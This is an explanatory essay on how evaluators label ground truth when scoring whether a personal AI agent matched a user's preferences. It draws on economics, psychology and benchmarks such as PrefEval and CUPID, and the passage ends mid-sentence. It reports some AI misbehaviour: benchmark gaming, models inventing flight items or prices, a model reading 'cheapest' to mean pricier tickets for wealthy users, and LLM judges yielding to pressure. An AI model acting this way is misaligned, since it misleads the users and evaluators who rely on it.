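# What Counts as Ground Truth When Judging Whether an AI Agent Matched a Person's Preferences

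## Preferences, labels and the problem of scoring an agent

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person, such as searching for a product and comparing offers, planning a trip or drafting a letter. Some agents also spend the person's money. Developers and researchers often judge such an agent by whether it chose what the person would have preferred. They compare its choice with an answer they treat as correct, usually called the ground truth. Ground truth about a preference can come from a stranger's guess, the person's own words or a purchase, and these sources often disagree.

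In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that people will want the same things from a software agent as from a human one: the ability to do the job, knowledge of their preferences, and faithfulness in acting on them. They expect buyers to rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) to compare agents, and to worry that developers will game those benchmarks.

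Travel is a convenient test case because agents have begun to buy tickets. Google's assistant in Search compares flights and completes hotel bookings, but the user still buys the plane ticket from the airline or a booking site, as Byers (2026) explains in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*. Vayo, an agent from Booking.com's parent company, books flights as well, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026). FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a November 2026 demonstration in which an agent found, booked and paid for a real flight after the user had approved that booking and its price. The payment would not have gone through if the transaction had differed from what the user approved. This check guards against unauthorized charges, but it does not establish that the user would have picked that ticket,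 since people can approve an offer without looking at the alternatives.

### How a preference-match test works

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent to buy "the cheapest flight" from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the lowest-priced ticket, which has an extremely long layover and may be nonrefundable. The traveller would have wanted to avoid the layover but never thought to rule it out.

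To turn this into a test, an evaluator needs a person, a set of options, the agent's pick, a label and a rule for scoring. Suppose the agent had three itineraries to choose from (the figures are invented):

- Long: $900, with a 22-hour layover
- Medium: $1,050, with a five-hour layover
- Short: $1,400, with a ninety-minute layover

The agent picks Long. The preference label records which of the three this traveller prefers. The agent scores one for this decision if the label is also Long, and zero otherwise. The match rate is the share of decisions on which the agent's choice equals the person's own, so an agent that agrees with the traveller on seven trips out of ten has a match rate of 70%. The measure ignores the size of a miss, so missing by $10 lowers the rate as much as missing by a night on an airport bench.

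A match rate also means little without a no-information baseline, the match rate of an agent that knows nothing about the individual. If 65 travellers in 100 would take Medium, an agent that buys Medium for everybody scores 65%. Ellis and Huang measured such a baseline in an experiment where a language model predicted which of two lotteries each of 267 people would choose, over 13 pairs. The model was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the person's written description of their preferences, and 74% with a record of their earlier choices. The description therefore added six percentage points to the baseline. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. Part of the difference between that and 65% arises because one lottery was plainly better in two of the 13 pairs. Getting both of those right and tossing a coin on the other eleven would give about 58%. The rest presumably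 comes from tastes that most people share.

An agent can also fail before its picks are compared with the person's preferences. *Choice via AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats an agent as a function that picks something from each menu of options. It separates whether the picks agree with the person's preferences from whether the agent picks only things on the menu and whether its picks are consistent with one another. Picking things that aren't on the menu is a practical concern. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on choosing flights, health insurance and graduate programmes, and had to leave out 5 of the 39 combinations of model and task because some models made up items or prices.

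### Why arithmetic is easier to score

The correct label for 17 times 24 is 408, no matter who supplies it. If two annotators write down different products, at least one has made a mistake, and a third person can find out which. But if one traveller prefers Long and another prefers Short, neither has made a mistake, so a label is useful only if it records whose preference it is.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, draw the same line between question answering, where one "ground truth" holds for all users, and personalization, where a single request has many good answers and people differ over which is best. Much of the flight task is of the first kind. Anyone with the list of fares can check whether the ticket goes to Washington, whether the date is right and whether $900 is the lowest price. But the list doesn't show whether this traveller would rather have paid $150 more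 and waited 17 hours less. Philosophers and economists disagree about what sort of fact that is, and whether such a fact always exists, but an evaluator still has to assign a label.

### Five labels for one ticket

At least five things could go in that column. The table gives invented but ordinary answers for one traveller, whose agent has bought Long.

| Label | What the evaluator has | Itinerary it favours | Result for the agent |
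|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator's guess from a profile | "Senior executive, flies every month" | Short | Fails |
| The written instruction | "The cheapest flight" | Long | Passes |
| A survey answer | "I'd pay $500 more to avoid a night in an airport" | Short | Fails |
| The traveller's own paid booking | With her own money, she buys the $1,050 ticket | Medium | Fails |
| Her verdict after the trip | "It was fine, I slept through most of it" | Long | Passes |

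The agent did the same thing in every row, but it passes in two and fails in three. An evaluator who reported only one row could not see that the result varies.

A guess made from a profile depends heavily on what the profile includes. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), researchers gave shopping agents one-line descriptions they had written themselves, such as "The user is on a tight budget." An annotator with only that line would mark Long as correct. The guess also depends on the annotator's instructions. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators guessed which of two responses a famous person, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would prefer. The instructions told them to mark down any response that conflicted with the person's ideology, and not to "overthink" it by imagining that the person might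 like to read an opposing view. LeCun might have liked to read one, but annotators who followed the instructions could not consider that possibility.

A language model that makes the guess instead of a human is usually called an LLM judge. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which the judge receives the user's request, a profile and the assistant's solution, and assesses whether the assistant took the user's specific preferences into account. The judge relies on the profile and cannot ask the user anything.

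The written instruction looks like the safest label because it comes from the traveller and concerns this trip. Priyanshu and colleagues tested whether models would follow it when they also had a profile of the user. They offered each model 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and invented users who differed in wealth but made identical requests. When the request was for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for the wealthy personas and $128 for the low-income ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Priyanshu and colleagues call the $336 result a failure, as it is when judged by the instruction, but an annotator guessing what rich people like might accept it as good personalization. They concede that richer users might prefer the more expensive ticket when nobody has mentioned price, and their study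 had no real users who could have settled the question.

In the layover case, by contrast, the agent follows the instruction but still fails to match the traveller's preference. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish articulation limits, where the person can't list every circumstance in advance, from synthesis limits, where the agent misreads what the person did say. The unmentioned layover is an articulation limit. The $336 recommendation looks more like a synthesis limit, since Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models read "cheapest" relative to what they think the user can comfortably afford. A numerical price cap, which leaves less room for interpretation, brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instruction is therefore good evidence about what it mentions but poor evidence about everything else, and a few emails about an investment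 account are far too little evidence to override an instruction about price.

Another drawback of using a stated preference as a label is that the agent has already seen it. If "the cheapest flight" is both the agent's input and the evaluator's answer key, the test measures whether the agent follows instructions. Ellis and Huang separated the two by giving the model a person's written description and using the person's later choices as ground truth.

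Survey answers can differ from bookings because a traveller can say she would pay $500 to avoid a night in an airport without spending anything, but has to pay the money when she books. However, a booking is awkward to obtain. If the agent has already bought the ticket, the traveller never makes that purchase herself, so the evaluator must have her choose separately from the same list, preferably before she learns what the agent picked, or, failing that, use her bookings for other trips.

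Her verdict after the trip comes too late to guide the choice, and it covers only the itinerary she flew. She can report that the 22 hours were bearable, but not how Medium would have gone. Luck also affects her verdict, since a quiet terminal and an empty row of seats can lead her to rate a poor choice highly.

### Whose label it is

A first-person label comes from the person whose preference it is, while a third-person label comes from somebody else, or from a model, on that person's behalf. In the flight case, the annotator's guess is third-person and the other four labels are first-person. Of those four, the instruction, the survey answer and the later verdict are stated preferences, because in each the person says what they prefer. Only the paid booking is a revealed preference, which is one implied by a person's choices.

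*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how far third-person labels of emotions stray from first-person ones. The study collected 729 social media posts from 123 writers, who marked which of 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral") each of their posts expressed. Six other people and five language models then labelled every post. Their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, and annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than those who did not. These figures do not apply to preferences among flights, but the same difficulty probably does, because in both cases an outsider has to infer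 a private state from a small amount of writing.

Li and colleagues consider outside annotators appropriate where the answer is objective, as in picking out the names in a text, and where the task is to record the outsider's own reaction, as in deciding whether a comment is toxic.

A label worded in the first person can still be a third-person label. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents remember users' preferences, a model plays simulated users and rates an assistant's replies "as the user". The benchmark also scores the same replies with a single rubric for all users. The in-character rating was lower than the rubric score on 11.0% of the items for one simulated user and on 21.5% for another, so the scorer's point of view affected the result even with no human involved. All of these ratings are third-person labels, because there is no real person whose preference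 the simulator could be reporting.

### Reliability and construct validity

Two terms from measurement theory describe what can go wrong with a label. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If the traveller picks Medium on Monday and Long on Thursday from an identical list, her label is unreliable, and no agent that gives a fixed answer can match her both times. A label is also unreliable if two annotators read the same profile and mark different tickets, and a fixed answer can't match both of them.

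Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. It depends on what the evaluator claims the test measures as much as on which answer is labelled correct. A test that marks the lowest fare as correct is a sound test of whether an agent follows instructions about price. The same scores would be misleading as evidence that the agent knows what travellers want, because an agent could get full marks just by sorting the fares.

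Labels can be highly reliable but have low validity. In Li and colleagues' study, the language models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but their labels still fell well short of the authors' own. Similarly, ten annotators who read "senior executive, flies every month" might all mark Short without hesitation, even though the traveller bought the $1,050 ticket.

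## Theories of what a preference is

A label can be wrong about a traveller's preference only if there is a fact about what she prefers. A traveller who has flown from Melbourne to Washington many times may know how much she would pay to avoid a 22-hour layover, but one who has never considered it may have no view until an evaluator asks, and her answer may then depend on how the question is worded. Theories of preference differ on whether the second traveller has a preference at all, and so on which of the five labels for her ticket an evaluator should trust.

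### Preference as consistent choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy at given prices, without appeal to utility or other states of mind. On this approach, a preference is a pattern in a person's choices. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have bought another for the same money or less, economists call the first bundle revealed preferred to the second.

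The pattern has to be consistent, and an economist can check whether it is. Suppose a buyer makes these two purchases (the figures are invented):

| Day and prices | Cost of 1 coffee and 2 sandwiches | Cost of 2 coffees and 1 sandwich | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: coffee $1, sandwich $2 | $5 | $4 | 1 coffee and 2 sandwiches |
| Tuesday: coffee $2, sandwich $1 | $4 | $5 | 2 coffees and 1 sandwich |

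On Monday she could have bought two coffees and one sandwich and spent the remaining dollar on something else she likes. She bought one coffee and two sandwiches instead, so if she always prefers more to less, she must rank that bundle strictly higher. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite order, so no single ranking fits both days.

The general form of this test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which forbids loops of any length. A buyer fails it if her purchases reveal that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with at least one of those comparisons strict. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys what economists have built on it. The central result, Afriat's theorem (1967), is that a buyer's purchases pass the test if and only if she could have been maximizing some utility function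 (a numerical score that rises as she gets more).

Afriat's proof turns on whether two sets of numbers exist. Each day's bundle gets a score *u*, and each day gets a positive number *λ*, roughly the extra score that one more dollar would have bought. For every pair of days *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of bundle *s* on day *t* − cost of bundle *t* on day *t*).

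In the example, the bracket equals 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions. Tuesday's bundle must therefore score lower than Monday's by at least Monday's *λ*, and Monday's bundle must score lower than Tuesday's by at least Tuesday's *λ*. No numbers can satisfy both conditions. When suitable numbers exist, a simple linear programme can find them.

Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the assumption that more is better, any set of purchases fits a buyer who is indifferent between everything. They also note that a perfectly consistent buyer can fail the test if every good is sold only in whole units. The coffee example avoids this problem if she can spend her spare dollar on something sold in any quantity.

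Passing the test leaves much about the buyer's preferences unknown. If the traveller can afford all three itineraries and books Medium, her choice puts Medium at the top, but it doesn't show whether she ranks Long above Short. If Medium sells out before the agent gets there, the evaluator has no label for the choice between Long and Short.

Real purchases often violate GARP. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites work by Youmbi on British household spending, in which choices across a population of consumers generally violated GARP but passed a weaker test that compares only two purchases at a time. A person who chose this way could give a definite answer to every question of the form "A or B?" and still have no best option among three. An evaluator could then label pairs of tickets but not whole menus. Small violations may be tolerable, and Afriat later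 suggested grading them by how much money the buyer seems to waste, which is one dollar in five in the coffee example.

### Reading a ranking from an agent's picks

An evaluator can examine the agent's choices in the same way. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas ask when a user could tell from an agent's recommendations that it ranks options as she does. Their agent first forms its own version of the menu, which may omit some options and include others that nobody offered. It then picks the option it ranks highest in that version, and the user sees only that pick.

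The weakest condition they impose is monotonicity: adding options to the real menu never removes any from the set the agent considers. This condition doesn't let the user verify the agent's ranking. Suppose the traveller ranks Medium first, Long second and Short third. Her agent ranks Short first, Medium second and Long third, but a faulty filter hides Short from it, and it always considers Long, even when no airline is selling it. From any menu with at least two of the three tickets, the agent picks exactly what she would have picked, so its match rate is 100%. The fault would show only if Short were the sole ticket on offer, when the agent would recommend Long, or if a developer repaired the filter, when it would start buying Short.

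Kops and Tsakas then strengthen the condition to double monotonicity, which also requires that if one menu as the agent reads it is contained in another, the real menus are too. They prove that the agent can then misread menus only by relabelling the options consistently, for example by always taking Long for Medium, Medium for Short and Short for Long. The user can then infer the agent's whole ranking from its picks and compare it with her own. But the agent may still recommend a ticket that is not on the menu. To rule this out, they add idempotence, which means that applying the agent's interpretation a second time changes nothing. An agent that meets both conditions must read every menu correctly, so it agrees with the user on every menu if and only if its ranking is the same as hers.

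Those proofs assume that somebody has seen the agent's pick from every possible menu. Three tickets can be combined into seven menus, and ten tickets into 1,023. The proofs also assume that the user has one strict ranking that the agent can share, which many psychologists doubt.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people can choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Such results led Slovic, Lichtenstein, Amos Tversky and others to think that people often construct a preference while answering a question instead of reporting one they already have.

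The experiments used pairs of bets with almost equal average payoffs. In one pair, the "P bet" offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The "$ bet" offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers came from one ranking, each student's chosen bet would also have had the higher price. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet.

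Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 of the students never reversed in the opposite direction. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, because students rated their preferences just as strong on pairs they reversed as on pairs they didn't.

That experiment didn't use real money. In another, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Even so, 32% of the pairs ended in the predicted reversal and only 5% in the opposite one.

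If an evaluator treated the bet each student priced higher as the right answer, an agent that copied every student's choices perfectly would have a low match rate. Based on the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report, it would have scored only 54% in the first experiment and 63% with real money, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

Their explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards, while someone choosing has no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The size of the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and the size of the possible wins affected only what they would pay. Even two questions about money can give different answers, since reversals were less common in this experiment, where people named the most they would pay for a bet, than when they had earlier named the least they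 would accept for one.

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) studied why people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. They traced most of these reversals to a failure of procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. People overprice bets that offer a small chance of a large prize. Circular preferences did not adequately explain the reversals. Someone may therefore choose consistently between bets and still misprice them, so an evaluator could reasonably prefer choices to prices as labels, especially for an agent whose job is to choose. But the reversals alone don't establish that the choices are right and the prices wrong.

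### Choice blindness

Another line of experiments misleads people about which answer they gave. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 cases (13%), and by the most generous count in no more than 26%. They did not notice more often when the two faces looked less alike.

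They also explained choices they hadn't made, with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the ones they had. Some gave reasons that fitted only the substituted face. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. It extends to opinions that people might be expected to know well. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

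Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of work that produces many preference labels for AI. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 conversations and picked the better of two AI responses. Four times per person, Wu displayed the rejected response on the next page, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a justification. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer *is* a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

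The 91% is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. Labelling platforms don't normally swap people's answers after they click, and the original clicks in this experiment may have been sincere. Participants judged which response was better in someone else's conversation, so they had little personal stake in the outcome. Many pairs were probably hard to decide between, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. They also saw only one response while they wrote, whereas professional annotators often see both.

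What people said about the swapped responses is more informative than how many swaps they missed. Wu used language models, followed by manual checks, to sort the justifications by which response they described:

| Justification | Number | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the response the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
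| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Of the 182 justifications without an objection, more fitted the original choice than the substitute. Johansson and colleagues had also recorded some explanations that could only be about the original choice. For example, one person said they had chosen the woman because of her smile, though the photograph they were holding showed a solemn face. So some trace of the original choice evidently survives the swap.

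People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people, who guessed which of two photographs had scored higher for beauty in a competition. The computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected at once to 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants tried to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs. In total, they had either objected to or later picked out 92% of the swaps. They rarely picked out pairs that had not been swapped. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swap, but 31 identified it later. Participants' pupils widened both at swaps they mentioned and at swaps they didn't. Of the 10 who never objected, nine said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

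Grassi and colleagues made the swaps easier to notice than most earlier researchers had, giving participants five seconds to study each picture and using no sleight of hand, so their 92% may not apply to Wu's task. The rate of objections clearly depends on the set-up. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of altered political answers in one experiment and 41% in another with a different design. Nine of Wu's participants also kept quiet, objecting to none of their swaps but describing the manipulation when questioned afterwards.

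Even if every participant had secretly noticed the swap, this would show only that people remember what they chose. They could have formed the preference a few seconds earlier, when they first saw the two options. Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that someone had no preference either, since people can forget or overlook things they care about. Better evidence that people construct preferences when asked would be a swap that changes what they choose later, but the findings on this conflict. Wu cites one experiment in which false feedback about faces affected later choices, and another in Sweden in which false feedback shifted voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Participants there were also less confident about swapped answers than about their own, even when they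 didn't detect the swap. The preference reversals are stronger evidence that a question can shape its answer, because they involve no deception and appear when people answer carefully.

Replacing the annotator with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked 15 language models, released in 2024 and 2025, to choose between two responses, then spoke as if they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some relied on their own written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 1.5% of the time when it had written out its reasoning and 52% of the time when it had given only its choice. When Wu instead described a model's choice correctly but pressed it to reconsider, the typical model gave way in 91% of cases. Newer judges may be steadier, but a label from an LLM judge can also depend on the conversation that produced it.

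### Preferences that settle with practice

The economist Charles Plott interpreted inconsistent answers more optimistically. His discovered preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people often choose impulsively when a decision is unfamiliar, and that their choices become consistent as they gain practice and see the results. On this account, the traveller does have a preference about long layovers, but she may need to experience a few before her bookings reflect it.

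The reversal experiments test this only in part. When Lichtenstein and Slovic used real money and repeated questions, 56% of P-bet choices led to a reversal, compared with 83% in the hypothetical version. The drop fits Plott's hypothesis, but the bets also differed, and the real-money experiment had only 14 participants. They had practice rounds with real outcomes, but they played the bets that counted only after setting all their prices, so they could not learn from those results.

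It is also hard to tell whether someone has discovered a preference or formed one through habit. A traveller who takes ten cheap flights with long layovers may learn that she never minded them, or she may get used to something she would once have paid to avoid. Her later choices will be stable in both cases. One way to tell these apart is to give similar people different experiences and see whether they end up choosing alike. If their choices depend on the order in which they tried the options, experience has helped create their preferences.

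Plott writes in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that the theory of rational choice can fail when economists test it directly, and that they keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. Economists mostly want to explain markets and committees, where one person's odd choices may matter little, but an evaluator who wants to know what one traveller prefers can't average out that traveller's mistakes.

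An evaluator who accepts the discovered preference theory would take labels from people who know the kind of decision well, and would ask them more than once to see whether their answers have settled. This is practical for groceries but much harder for a once-in-a-lifetime trip.

### Choices that deserve to count

Some economists treat people's choices as evidence about what is good for them, but don't count every choice. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed setting aside choices made under suspect conditions, such as when the person misunderstood the options. Suppose the traveller books Long on a website that hides layovers until after payment, and books Medium when she can see the full details. Their method would discard the first booking and count only her choice of Medium.

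Now suppose she sees all the details both times, but picks Long when the site sorts by price and Medium when it sorts by travel time. Neither sort order misleads her, so an evaluator has no obvious reason to discard either choice. Bernheim and Rangel would say that neither ticket is unambiguously better for her. An evaluator who followed them would have to accept both tickets or drop the item.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that much behavioural welfare economics treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, whose true preferences would emerge if the faults were corrected. They see no good psychological grounds for believing in that inner agent. If they are right, nobody can find out which ticket the traveller "really" prefers by removing the effect of the sort order, because she may have no ranking that is independent of how a site presents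 the tickets.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of options once she has considered everything she thinks is relevant. Her choices are evidence of this ranking only when combined with her beliefs. If she buys Long because she thinks the layover lasts two hours, the purchase doesn't show that she would accept a layover of 22 hours. Hausman also separates preference from self-interest. She might rank Long first because she is saving money for her sister, even though Medium would be better for her. A faithful agent should presumably buy Long in that case, so an evaluator who asks which ticket would be best for her is judging the agent against her self-interest rather than her preference.

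Others doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as assistant. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also objects that preference rankings mix what people value with impulse, addiction and social pressure. For example, a record of time spent scrolling doesn't show whether the user enjoys it or can't stop. Economists can exclude some of these choices, as Bernheim and Rangel do, but someone must first decide which conditions are suspect, using information beyond the choices themselves.

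Their other complaint is that rankings leave out people's reasons. Two travellers may both rank Medium above Long, one because of a bad back and the other because of a meeting the next morning. If an airline starts offering a bed during the 22-hour layover, the first may switch to Long, but the second will not. An agent that had learned only their past rankings would have the same label for both travellers and could not tell which one might switch.

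Edelman and colleagues would represent values and norms in a more structured form, so that a system could work out how they apply to a new case. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. An agent still has to buy one ticket, and if an evaluator scores it against the traveller's reasons, someone must judge which ticket those reasons favour. That person may guess wrong, just as an annotator with a profile can. The argument supports recording reasons alongside choices more strongly than it supports doing without choices.

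### What each theory would put in the label column

Under most of these views, Medium would be the label for a well-informed, experienced traveller who books it repeatedly and still endorses it on reflection. The views differ on what to do when her answers conflict.

| View | Is there a fact for the agent to match? | What goes in the label column |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Yes, if her choices are consistent | The ticket she buys from the same menu |
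| Constructed preference | Often not before someone asks | Her answer, along with how the evaluator asked; for an agent that chooses, a choice |
| Discovered preference | Yes, but she may not know it yet | Her choice after practice with similar trips |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Sometimes | The ticket favoured by her choices once the suspect ones are gone; more than one ticket if the rest conflict |
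| Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden | Possibly none that is independent of context | What she chooses in a stated context, with no claim about a truer preference behind it |
| Hausman | Yes, if she has weighed the options | Her ranking after considering everything she thinks relevant, with accurate information |
| Edelman and colleagues | Yes, but it concerns her values as well as her ranking | Her reasons and the standards an assistant should meet, from which someone judges the ticket |

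## Benchmarks whose labels are written on the user's behalf

All these theories assume a person who has a preference or could form one if asked. Many personalization benchmarks, which score how well a system adapts to individual users, have no such person. A researcher or a language model invents the user and writes down what the user prefers. The benchmark then uses this third-person label as ground truth, and no real user can dispute it.

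### PrefEval

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether a chatbot acts on something the user said earlier. In one item, the invented user says they would rather not stay in historic hotels, which they find "too old-fashioned". After the conversation moves on to unrelated subjects, the user asks for the best hotels in Rome. Many of Rome's best-known hotels are historic, so a chatbot that doesn't account for the earlier remark will probably recommend one.

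Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, wrote about 10,000 pairs of this kind, each with a note on why the question would be hard to answer without breaking the preference. Human labellers and two language models removed faulty pairs, such as those where the question contradicted the preference or already fitted it. Zhao and colleagues also asked five models the questions without mentioning the preference, and favoured the pairs where the answers broke it most often. They picked 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 remaining pairs by hand, about 50 on each of 20 topics.

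Favouring those pairs means that a chatbot with no information about the user's preference would almost never satisfy it by chance, so one that recommends only modern hotels in Rome has probably used what the user told it. But the failure rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots disappoint people in ordinary use, where few questions conflict so directly with an earlier remark.

Claude 3 Sonnet also serves as the LLM judge. It checks whether an answer recommends something that breaks the preference, mentions a preference, gets that preference wrong, and is helpful. An answer passes if it is helpful and breaks nothing. A list of three modern hotels would pass. A list that includes a historic hotel would also pass if the chatbot mentions the preference and explains how to avoid the conflict. A chatbot that only asks what the user dislikes about old hotels would fail, because under the judge's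 instructions a question without suggestions is unhelpful. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found errors in 5%. The score does not measure whether anybody would enjoy staying at the three modern hotels.

With ten unrelated exchanges between the remark and the question, six models followed the preference only 10% to 17% of the time, averaged over all topics. Zhao and colleagues then added one sentence to the question, reminding the model to respect the user's preference, and five of the six rose above 84%. They ran some newer models on the restaurant questions alone:

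| Model | After 10 exchanges | With reminder | After 300 exchanges | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

After ten exchanges, GPT-4o could evidently find and apply the remark, but it rarely did so without a reminder. After 300 exchanges, the reminder helped much less, which suggests that the model had trouble finding the remark. Zhao and colleagues could tell these two failures apart because they had put the remark in the conversation themselves.

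PrefEval also has versions in which the user never states the preference. In one, the user asks about hotels in Paris, chooses "a cozy three-story boutique hotel" over three high-rises, and adds that high-rises don't appeal. The exchange is labelled with a preference for nothing taller than three storeys. A real traveller who said the same things might be happy on the fifth floor, or might have picked the hotel because it is near the Seine. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice among four options doesn't establish the preference with certainty. They consider the error acceptable because the best method still followed about 90% of preferences early in a conversation.

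### CUPID

The user in PrefEval has one fixed preference per item. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *CUPID* around preferences that depend on the situation and that the user reveals only by reacting to a chatbot's work. One invented user, Marcus Chen, teaches chemistry. For his regular class, he wants slides built around visual demonstrations and animations, with hidden text notes for absent students. For his college-level Advanced Placement class, he wants full written explanations and only small diagrams in the corners.

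Kim and colleagues produced such items in several steps, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. The model expands a one-sentence description of a person into a short biography, using assigned personality traits, values and a style of making decisions.
2. It invents eight things in that person's life, such as a colleague, a tool or a class, and a preference to go with each. Two of the preferences must contradict each other.
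3. It writes 13 requests that the person might make of a chatbot over time. Each request mentions one of the eight things but leaves out the preference.
4. GPT-4o plays the person, and a small Llama model plays the chatbot. GPT-4o scores every reply from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference and complains indirectly until a reply earns a 10. Kim and colleagues chose a weak chatbot on purpose, since its mistakes give the simulated user more to complain about.
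5. The researchers cut the series down to eight past conversations and one new request.

The model under test receives the eight conversations and the new request, and must identify which preference applies. If the request concerns the Advanced Placement slides, the model should ignore whatever the teacher said about animations. The benchmark has 756 such histories, three for each of 252 invented people. In a third of the histories, the person reverses a preference partway through.

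GPT-4o scores an inferred preference by splitting it and the label into short checklists. Each entry gets 1 if the other text fully covers it, 0.5 if the other text partly covers it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the label splits into "full written explanations" and "small diagrams in the corners", and the tested model infers "detailed text, a formal tone and few pictures". The label's entries get 1 and 0.5, so recall, the share of the label that the model recovered, is 1.5 out of 2, or 75%. The model's three entries get 1, 0 and 0.5, so precision, the share of its answer that matched the label, is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%.

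The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 65% recall and 49% precision. When Kim and colleagues gave it only the conversations relevant to the request, those figures rose to 85% and 70%. When they told the models the preference and asked them to carry out the request, all but the smallest averaged more than 8.6 out of 10. Carrying out a preference was therefore easy for these models, and their main difficulty was picking the right one out of the history.

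Kim and colleagues also recruited 252 people online to check the items. For each item, two people read the simulated user's relevant messages, marked whether the messages expressed or hinted at each part of the preference, and checked that the new request didn't give the preference away. The researchers then revised about 9% of the items. This is a good check on whether the task has a solution. But the people rated only how realistic the requests were (4.08 out of 5 on average), and the researchers didn't ask any chemistry teachers whether they would want diagrams in corners.

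### Other ways to write the labels

In PersonalLLM, a simulated user is a set of weights. Zollo and colleagues began with ten reward models, which are programs trained to score how good a response is. The score that simulated user *i* gives to response *y* on request *x* is

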